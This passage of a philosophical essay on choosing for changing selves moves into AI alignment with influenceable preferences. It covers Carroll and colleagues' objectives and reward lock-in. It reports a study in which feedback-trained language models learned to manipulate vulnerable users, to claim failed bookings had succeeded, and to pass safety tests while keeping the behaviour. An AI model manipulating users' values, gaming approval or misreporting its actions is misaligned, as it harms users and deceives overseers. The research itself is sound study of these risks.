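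She proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Someone who values this discovery for its own sake can rationally have a child, and someone who doesn't can rationally decline. Pettigrew objects that novelty is only one of the things that make an outcome valuable. If we may ignore the others, we could just as well choose by moral or aesthetic value alone.

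*Choosing to be changed* argues that people can often make such choices without imagining the experience. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a Syrian hospital. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that being a doctor and helping people in need matter to her, and this gives her a good reason to go. The answer is plausible for Julia because the work expresses commitments she already has. It is less helpful for someone whose commitments support both options, and it doesn't explain why current values should decide.

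Pettigrew treats ignorance of one's later values like any other uncertainty. Suppose surveys suggest that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone with no better evidence about themselves can use these shares as probabilities:

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If child-free life is worth 0 on the same scale, they should stay child-free, even though 70% of parents value parenthood positively. Paul replies that a person who decides this way is alienated from the decision, because statistics about other people have replaced their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the person's own future utilities, so using them differs from deferring to society's moral opinions. I find this a convincing answer to the problem of ignorance. But the survey measures the value of parenthood by parents' values, and a child-free person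 can't learn from it how much those values should count.

### One lasting value

Perhaps values never change, and only the things that satisfy them do. Pettigrew imagines that on Monday a friend offers to bring him ice cream on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate at the end of it, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating throughout, and different flavours provide it on different days. His brother jokingly judged a future meal by his present tastes when he refused to learn to like broccoli: "Then I would end up eating it and I hate it!"

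We can apply this idea more widely by assuming that people always value getting what they prefer at the time. We then score each moment of a life by the person's preferences at that moment and add up the scores. This is easy to write as a Markov reward if the state includes the person's current preferences, and it closely resembles the reward of the hedonistic agent that willingly takes a pill to make itself love comfort.

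Chinara's novel shows what this method misses. While she is writing, she will care a lot about having finished a novel and very little about the work itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having written it. Suppose the writing takes three years and we also count the five years afterwards. She values a finished novel at 10 while writing and at 0 later, and a year of ordinary life without the project is worth 1.

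| | Each year scored by that year's preferences, then added up | Whole life scored by each year's preferences, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Write the novel | 0 | 3.75 |
| Don't write it | 8 | 1 |

By the first column, she shouldn't write the novel, because she never has a finished one in a year when she wants it. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it, since people can work towards things they won't enjoy or even live to see. Writing it can be rational by the second column, because while she is writing she can care about a later year. But that column counts every year's preferences about her whole life, which is already a form of averaging.

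Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment also makes it too easy to give up one's values. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work. The conservation job would suit her and leave her values as they are. Police work would frustrate her at first but would probably make her value conformity more, until she liked the job. Suppose conservation scores 7 by her current values, and police work scores 4 by her current values and 8 by those it would produce. Over a long career, police work gets the higher total, and would do so however far her values had to move. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to drop it whenever another value was easier to satisfy.

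### Changed values as changed beliefs

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish preferences that change because people learn something about the world from those that change fundamentally. If people's utilities are their best estimates of one correct utility function, as one theory holds, then every change of values comes from learning. A new parent who says that holding their baby taught them the importance of family would be reporting a discovery.

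This would make the problem much easier, because people already have to deal with the fact that their beliefs will change. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *Reflection Principle*, under which my confidence in a claim now should equal the average of the levels of confidence I may have later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(X) = the sum, over each later set of beliefs P*ᵢ*, of P(I will have P*ᵢ*) × P*ᵢ*(X).

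If I think I am equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, I should be 65% confident today.

Pettigrew applies this to Effie, who is 20 and considering joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is really worth 9 or 1, while civilian life is worth 5 either way. By 30 she will be 90% confident of one answer or the other, and she can't predict which.

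| | At 20 | At 30, if drawn to the army | At 30, if put off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlist | 5 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Don't enlist | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The score Effie gives enlisting when she is 20 is the average of the two scores she might give it at 30, so it makes no difference whether she uses her current values or her expected later ones. Pettigrew's 2018 draft lists the later scores for not enlisting as 1.8 and 8.2, but its own figures imply that both should be 5.

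The principle fails when later beliefs are worse than present ones. Someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be sure they are floating in outer space, but they shouldn't start believing it now. Pettigrew treats Fernando's case similarly. Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity and wants to, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give that money to his children. He can ignore this change if it is irrational.

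The principle fails even if we limit it to later beliefs that are rational and reached by a rational route. Fernando's partner, Franklin, prefers health charities to educational ones. He expects to reverse this order as he ages, and he thinks both orders are reasonable. His later self will be no better informed, so he has no obligation to adopt its view today. He can treat that view as evidence, but how much weight he should give it depends on how reliable he thinks it is. Pettigrew borrows an example in which ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, and nobody can predict who the tenth will be. If I judge a claim to be true, I should be 90% confident in it. If a randomly chosen colleague disagrees, I should drop to 50%, because I am as likely to be the odd one out as they are.

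On this theory, people should take such evidence into account and then choose by their current beliefs about value. Pettigrew thinks people should choose by their current beliefs but not by their current values, because he doubts that objective facts settle how much better a life spent in nature is than one spent among books. He compares one person's different selves to a group. If I decide for the group using my own well-informed beliefs, I treat nobody unfairly, because we all want our beliefs to be true, but if I use my own values, the others can complain that I ignored theirs.

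### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a choice that affects several selves like a choice for several people. The person uses their current beliefs about what will happen and scores each possible life by a weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and future selves give it:

*U*(life) = α₁*U*₁(life) + α₂*U*₂(life) + … + α*ₙ**U**ₙ*(life), where the weights α add up to 1.

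Giving all the weight to the current self produces the realistic agent, which abandons its values only when doing so serves them. Pettigrew calls this a tyranny of the current self. He thinks it is the opposite mistake to scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment.

If *w* is the weight of Aneri's later self, and everyone before the change shares her current values, her two careers score as follows.

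| | By current values | By the values she would hold later in that career | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Police | 4 | 8 | 4 + 4*w* |

Police work wins if *w* is greater than (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75, and the careers tie if it is exactly 0.75. Pettigrew's own numbers are 6 for conservation, and 2 and 18 for police work, which lower the threshold to 0.25. In both versions, only the selves who would exist if Aneri chose a career score that career. Her future self as a police officer might think little of conservation, but that doesn't count against the conservation job, because that self would not exist if Aneri took it.

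If every year has equal weight, which career Aneri should choose depends on her age when she decides. Suppose we count her life from 18 to 65 and she would acquire an officer's values two years after joining the police. If she chooses at 25, those values cover 38 of the 47 years, or 81%, and she should join. If she chooses at 35, they cover only 60%, and she should choose conservation. It makes some sense for older people to have more reason to remain as they are, but a difference of one year in her age could change which career she should choose.

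For any fixed set of weights, the average is an ordinary utility function over whole lives, and a reward function can express it. For the reward to be Markov, the state might have to record more than the person's current values. In Chinara's case, finishing the novel earns points because of what she wanted during the previous three years, so the state has to record those wants. The average also requires a number from every self. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that a change in preferences can include gaining or losing a comparison between two options, and a self who can't rank parenthood against child-free life has no number to contribute.

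### Putting the selves on one scale

As with weights based on meta-preferences, we can average the selves' utilities only after giving them a common zero and unit. We can't avoid this by combining rankings instead, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions together: respecting unanimous preferences, giving nobody the final say on everything, and making the order of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

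In many group decisions it is enough to fix the unit, because adding a constant to one member's scores raises every option equally. This isn't true for Aneri, since her police self's scores count in only one of the options. Adding 4 to all of that self's scores turns the 8 into 12 and lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375, even though that self's preferences haven't changed. We therefore have to fix the zero point as well.

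Pettigrew considers several ways to do this:

- We could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But if a man with a dark imagination keeps thinking of worse tortures, his score for a lemon ice cream rises each time, though he likes it no better.
- We could ask Aneri to imagine being each self and compare them. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this for comparisons between people, but if Paul is right, transformative changes are exactly where it fails.
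- We could look for something she values equally before and after, such as chocolate ice cream. But any full description of an outcome includes her job, and her score for that has changed.

He prefers to compare the change in how much someone values an outcome with the gap between two of her earlier values. Once Aneri is an officer, for example, she might judge that a particular police career has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer one specific outcome to another. This places her new score for that career on her old scale, and two such judgements fix the zero and unit of the new scale relative to the old one. The solution is ingenious, but Aneri can make these judgements only after she has changed. When she is choosing, she has to rely on people who have already become officers, as prospective parents rely on surveys.

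### When the risk is part of the value

Pettigrew measures a single self's utilities with a standard method based on gambles. If the best outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0, then an outcome scores 7.5 when the person considers it exactly as good as a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this method leaves out something important about changing oneself.

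Climbers value a summit partly because they might not have reached it. The method requires judging how good it would be to reach the summit for certain, but an ascent that couldn't fail would be a different experience. Randell thinks many transformative experiences are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of their colleagues, and part of the pride of staying committed comes from having faced that danger. Nobody values becoming jaded, but the job would mean less to the teacher without that risk.

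We could try to rescue the method by scoring "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell replies that this still guarantees success, and that it puts risk into a description that was supposed to contain only the result. The second objection seems weak to me, since we can represent a dislike of letting a coin decide one's career in the same way. But such descriptions make it harder to use gambles for measurement, because each new gamble changes what we are trying to measure.

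The objection applies to some choices more than others. Randell grants that marrying a long-standing partner may involve little risk, and that the danger a parent accepts on behalf of a child only makes the prospect worse. Expected utility already handles the separate, ordinary danger of ending up with bad values by giving those outcomes low scores and suitable probabilities.

### How much each self should count

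Pettigrew places very few limits on how much weight people give their past, present and future selves, and some weightings can have unwelcome results. Suppose someone in an oppressive society gives all three selves equal weight and can either campaign for reform or learn to approve of things as they are. Modest reform scores 4 with all three selves. Continued oppression scores 2 with the past and present selves but 10 with a future self who has come to like it. Reform averages 4 and continued oppression averages 14/3, or about 4.7, so the person should learn to approve of the oppression, a result Pettigrew finds intolerable.

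Pettigrew suggests that we might give no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible. For less extreme cases, he proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the current ones, at least on matters relevant to the choice. This resembles weighting welfare by connectedness, but here the weights apply to each self's opinion of the whole life. It should lead Fernando to commit his money to charity. Pettigrew thinks it would still do so however strongly the older Fernando wants to keep control of the money, because a more extreme later self also gets less weight.

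Whether this works depends on how quickly the weight falls as the later self's scores become more extreme. Suppose Fernando now scores committing the money at 6 and keeping it at 4, and his later self will score committing at 2 and keeping at *k*. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self has weight 1 − *w*, committing scores higher overall only when *w* × *k* is less than 2. At *k* = 10 the weight must be below 0.2, and at *k* = 40 it must be below 0.05. If the weight falls more slowly than 2/*k*, keeping the money will eventually score higher as *k* grows.

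Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises a different problem. In the published book, the older Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like such portraits now but will prefer to give to charity when she retires. If she favours nearby values, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's framework permits either weighting, so Burri doubts that it offers much practical guidance. Its rational requirements leave the weights open, and its advice depends almost entirely on them.

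Randell cites Yoaav Isaacs, who argues, much as Sarah Moss does, that people's current utilities can already take their future ones into account, so no compromise between selves is needed. As before, this doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided how much Fernanda's later wishes should count.

### Recommendations that change

The average can also rank the same options differently depending on how finely we describe them. Pettigrew illustrates this with a decision about adopting a girl called Sophie, which I have simplified here. The person now values being her parent at 2, whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and values not adopting at 1. As a parent, they would value an introverted Sophie at 6 and an extroverted one at −10, and would be 75% sure that she was an introvert. The parent's score for being Sophie's parent is therefore 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2. Both selves give adoption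 a 2, so with equal weights it beats not adopting.

Suppose we list the two kinds of Sophie separately. The average of the two selves' scores is 4 for the introvert and −4 for the extrovert. The person choosing thinks these equally likely, so adoption scores 0 and loses. The advice reverses because the score for the vaguer description depends partly on the parent's confidence that Sophie is an introvert, which the person choosing doesn't share. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that no further detail would change any self's score. This works in principle, but the person has to know in advance everything that any of their possible future selves might care about.

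If people give more weight to selves who resemble their present one, the choice they should make will change as they do. Suppose the nobleman's young self scores giving away the land at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self scores these at 2 and 9. At 25 he gives his young values a weight of 0.8 and his later ones 0.2, so giving the land away scores 8.4 and keeping it scores 1.8. At 50 he reverses the weights, so keeping it scores 7.2 and giving it away scores 3.6. Somebody could charge him a fee to draw up the document and another to cancel it. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way does not make a person irrational. But under this rule the nobleman should still extract the promise at 25 and ask for his release at 50, and the rule gives his wife no reason to follow one instruction over the other.

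## When the one who satisfies a person's preferences can also change them

The nobleman's wife has to decide which of her husband's wishes to follow, but she did nothing to change them. Many other helpers, such as teachers, doctors or software, may affect the wishes they are helping to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier wish or her present one. In another version, its developers have trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely satisfied,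 a result that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of states, actions and rewards by adding *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes everything in a person's mind that affects how they score what happens, such as their values, beliefs and mood. The model has

- states *s* of the outside world and cognitive states θ of the person;
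- actions *a*, which the AI system takes;
- transition probabilities P(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so that an action can change the person as well as the world;
- a separate reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ) for each cognitive state.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including those in which the person would be in a different cognitive state. Alice can therefore have an opinion today about meals she would eat after her worries had gone.

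Two reward functions may give different numbers even though the same policy is best under both. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

We need to know how someone would have changed without a system to tell whether the system influences them. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities. A way of scoring histories creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that scores best influences the person.

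These definitions apply regardless of motive and of whether the change is good. A tutor who gets a pupil interested in algebra influences the pupil, and a system whose only goal is to act at random influences the people around it if its actions happen to change them. Carroll and colleagues include such side effects, which some earlier definitions leave out, because they doubt that accidental influence is generally less harmful than deliberate influence.

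### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories for one step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back.

| | Scored by Bob's original values | Scored by his values as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
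| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

His original values imply that the system should never show him this material, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist, whereas his new values imply that it always should. No policy is best by both sets of values, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

What Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward* scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because he still has his original values, and each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*H*.

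| Number of steps | Constant exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing a person's preferences increases the system's reward as soon as the system plans more than two steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise total clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

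Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which there are two cognitive states and the person can't change back. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. This is because changing the person reduces the reward only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

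A defender of real-time reward might say that −100 understates Bob's objection, and that Bob should set a penalty large enough to outweigh everything that follows. But if Bob can adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, so can the conspiracy theorist, and neither has a reason to stop.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to influence a person in ways they would reject both before and after the change. Suppose doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0 by someone's original values, while the scores are 25 and 20 by the values that influence would give them. Doing nothing scores 5 points higher under both sets of values. Over three steps, constant inaction scores 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains only because the changed person scores everything 20 points higher. As with Aneri's two careers, this comparison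 means little unless both sets of scores share a zero point. Carroll and colleagues add that when all of a person's possible reward functions agree, the system should respect that agreement.

### Serving the values someone started with

A system that scores everything by a person's initial values seems to have no incentive to change them. This works for Bob if he starts with his original values, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, it will draw him back in, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because the system will have kept his values, and therefore his answer, the same.

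They describe a therapy chatbot with the same fault. Its developers learn what a user, Charlie, approves of at the start and then train the chatbot to maximise his approval over long conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A person's initial values can also give a system a reason to change those values. In an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. Judged by his initial values, the assistant's best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then wish he could stop.

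Derek resembles the marble collector who can get marbles only by coming to hate them, except that someone else makes the trade for him. His later misery has no effect on the assistant's best policy, which would be the same if he scored the poet's life at −1,000 a step instead of −10.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using several small examples. In one, a recommender system can show a user clickbait, meaning headlines that promise more than they deliver. Clickbait gets a high score at first but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the scores of later recommendations. In the table, "values" is short for the reward function that goes with a cognitive state.

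| Objective | What it scores | Why it seems right | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the values the person has then | People should judge each moment as they live it | It favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Every step, by the values the person has at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | It favours converting Bob even over a single step |
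| Initial reward | Every step, by the values the person had at the start | Ignoring later values seems to remove any reason to change them | It can lock Bob into conspiracy theories and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the values the person would probably have had by then without the system | People can develop without lock-in | Derek would have kept his ambition, so it still makes him a poet |
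| Constrained real-time reward | Each step, by the values the person has then, but only under policies that do not influence them | It rules out influence altogether | It rules out good influence too, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current values | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | It favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of values treated as correct | Some values may be better than others | Somebody has to choose them, and choosing Derek's ambition still makes him a poet |
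| ParetoUD | Each policy, by every set of values the person could reach, compared with inaction | The system should leave no version of the person worse off | For Bob, it allows only inaction |

Developers may use one of these objectives without choosing it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers from a language model, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because people judge the answers after reading them. A model can therefore get a better judgment by flattering people or hiding information from them. A weighted average of a person's selves, which is not among the eight objectives, has a related weakness if each self is weighted by how long it lasts, because the system can make some selves last longer.

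Myopic reward, which limits how far ahead a system optimizes, is an obvious way to try to stop it from manipulating people. A short horizon rules out schemes that take many steps, and it gives a change in someone's preferences less time to make up for the reward lost in producing it. But it also leaves out the harm that clickbait does later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a system with a longer horizon might learn to make its users addicted.

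It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. A video site might choose one video at a time, picking each by predicting how long the visitor will then stay on the site. But if the site keeps retraining its predictions on the results, and they are accurate enough, it will eventually settle on the same policy as a system that plans the whole visit.

### Only what every self would accept

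ParetoUD avoids choosing between a person's possible values. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

E[total reward by θ under the policy] ≥ E[total reward by θ under inaction].

Inaction always passes this test. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that no other policy can improve on under one set of values without doing worse under another. This allows influence, as long as the selected policy ranks at least as high as inaction under every set of values.

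For Bob, nothing but inaction passes. If the system exposes him to conspiracy theories on *k* of *H* steps, his original values give it a score of

10(*H* − *k*) − 100*k* = 10*H* − 110*k*.

Every exposure subtracts 110 points compared with inaction, so *k* must be 0, however much the conspiracy theorist would gain. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the main drawback of ParetoUD. They suggest that if a system can do nothing that every self would approve of, its designers should perhaps reconsider building it.

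The test also favours whichever values agree with the default. If "doing nothing" meant leaving Bob with a feed already full of conspiracy theories, the conspiracy theorist could veto the removal of any of them. A recommender system has to show something, so its designers must decide what counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

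Approval under every set of values is not always reassuring either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, and an AI system can raise the target by making him anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the system should make him anxious enough to aim for three units, so that he drinks two. By his original values, this raises his score from −1 to 0, which is ideal. By his new values, drinking two units scores −5, because he now misses a higher target and worries about it. The policy passes because ParetoUD compares it with inaction under each set of values, and none of them counts the change from calm to anxious as a loss in itself. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this influence is acceptable.

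### Why a richer state does not settle the matter

Adding a person's values to the state lets us write down many preferences about those values, but it doesn't by itself solve Bob's problem. The reward for a step would take the form R(*s*, θ, *a*, *s′*, θ′), where θ is his cognitive state before the step and θ′ is his state after it. We still have to choose the reward for a step that Bob disliked the prospect of beforehand and is glad of afterwards. If we use θ to choose it, we get real-time reward, with all its faults, and if we leave the choice open, we haven't specified what the system should do.

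Carroll and colleagues prove that if the state records the whole history, an ordinary reward function can express any way of scoring histories, including ones that favor converting Bob, so somebody still has to choose which scoring to use.

They argue that the numbers may not contain enough information to make the right choice. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she will be tired. The scores and probabilities are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would accept the nudge but object to what happens to Bob, yet any formula that uses only these numbers and probabilities must give the same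 answer in both cases.

One could object that the model omits relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a full enough description would distinguish Bob from Diana, but they doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact in practice, especially for a system that may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. People may also disagree about Diana, since nudging her when she has asked to be left alone could be paternalistic, even if she is grateful an hour later.

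The model also has no direct way to record that Bob objects to being changed, because his reward functions score what the system does to him but not the move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such moves, which would let the functions express meta-preferences. Bob could then give his conversion a large negative score, but the conspiracy theorist could give it a large positive one, so we would still have to decide whose score to use.

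### Manipulation learned from feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' approval produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played users who talked to it and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made approved replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

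Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. A booking assistant learned to say that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the dangers, and more of them went ahead.

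In a further test of the therapy chatbot, where only some users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise those users even when they made up just 2% of the total. It gave them bad advice and everyone else suitable advice. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

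All the users were simulated, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to spot by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results are good evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation, but weaker evidence about changing people's values, because most of the users already wanted what the model encouraged. The undecided users come closest to Bob, but Williams and colleagues call that part of the set-up unrealistic because the harmful choice always gave those users a good experience.

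### Measured effects on real people

Since then, experiments have measured how conversations with AI systems affect real people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave written advice on three dilemmas from real online posts. In one, someone had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about their values on a six-point scale. The researchers subtracted the importance of social values, such as security and care for others, from the importance of personal values, such as independence and success.

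Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The prompt told the model to be a "thinking partner", named no values and forbade it to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The measured effect of a conversation was

(change in the chat group's score) − (change in the reading group's score).

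This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call influence, but the comparison is with reading an AI's text rather than with having no AI.

Compared with the reading group, participants moved towards personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These effects are small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Participants put more weight on self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power, but their uncentred ratings for concern for others changed little. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

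A shift that disappears by the next task is probably a change in which values people had in mind. It isn't a lasting change in what they care about, but it could still affect a decision made straight after the conversation. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the effect. Participants' ratings of the assistant did not predict how far their values shifted, so a company could not have used those ratings to find out whom its product had influenced.

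Conversations that aim to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks after a five-minute chat, while neutral chats had no effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants discussed American defence spending with chatbots that all gave the same accurate facts. Some chatbots framed the facts in terms of pacifism and others in terms of economic conservatism. One conversation shifted people's views on spending in the intended direction if the framing matched their values, but tended to shift them the opposite way if it did not. Framing can therefore influence people without any false statements, though their existing values can protect them from it.

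In a longer study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI every day for 28 days. The share who named AI as a preferred partner for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who named a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The study had no group that used no AI, so something else could have caused this overall change. But the researchers also assigned participants different conversation topics. After adjusting for initial preference, the odds of preferring AI at the end were three times as high for people assigned personal topics as for those assigned non-personal ones, and 2.25 times as high for people free to discuss anything.

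This is a modest change in a single preference, but it matters for the objectives above. Someone who comes to prefer confiding in an AI will probably use it more, which gives the AI more chances to affect what they want. A company that measures success by use would count the change as a benefit, even if the person would not have welcomed it beforehand.

### Judging the path that preferences take

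Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and judge AI influence by how it changes preferences over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. In their view, people form all of these partly through interaction with other people, institutions and tools, so an AI system that people use every day inevitably helps shape them. They consider this influence acceptable if people's values remain coherent and people endorse the changes on reflection. The changes should also rest on good evidence, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave people more capable of directing their own lives.

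The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies to Carroll and colleagues. It agrees that someone has to decide which of a person's changing preferences count, but objects that requiring policies to be safe by every set of values makes alignment trivial, because the system may then be unable to do anything useful. It proposes managing influence responsibly instead of guaranteeing neutrality. Carroll and colleagues had described the same trade-off between adding value cautiously and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable, so the disagreement is mainly about which risk to take.

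Requiring good evidence is probably the most useful of these conditions because it distinguishes Bob, whose new outlook depends on false claims, from Diana, who does feel better after exercise. This condition helps less with Derek, who may know exactly what a poet's life is like and still change his mind about it.

The other conditions have the same problems as earlier tests of acceptable change, because the conversion itself may lead Bob to endorse it and someone still has to define manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. If so, regularly asking Bob whether he endorses his new outlook could help entrench it.

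A more modest proposal is to tell people about an assistant's values before they use it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested several ways of doing this. Some participants saw a description of the AI's values, either before or after answering questions about their own, and others saw the two sets of values side by side. This framing reduced reliance on the AI, but people can rely less on an assistant's text and still absorb some of its priorities. The description also has to match the assistant's actual effect. Rahman and colleagues' prompt named no values and forbade recommendations, so a label based on it would not have warned users that their priorities might shift.

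## Inferring these preferences from what people do and say

An assistant can respect people's wishes about their own values only if it can find out what those wishes are. The usual approach is to observe what people do and infer which reward function would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this inference requires assumptions beyond the observed behaviour, even for simple wishes.

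### One behaviour, several explanations

Like Armstrong's earlier work, the paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. If Ruth chooses meat over lentils every day in January, at least three such descriptions fit her choices.

| Ruth's planner | Reward for meat | Reward for lentils | What a helper maximising her reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Meat |
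| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Lentils |
| Chooses meat out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and descriptions like these can still fit everything she would do. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. So whatever a helper does without knowing which reward function is right, there is one under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

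When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that fit her must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so together they can't be much shorter. The habit explanation needs only those million bits and a brief instruction to ignore rewards, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible description of Ruth also gives a description that produces the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer.

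They also argue that the sensible description is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to separate her preferences from her mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description must specify how much of each price reflects preference and how much reflects bias, which the habit explanation does not do.

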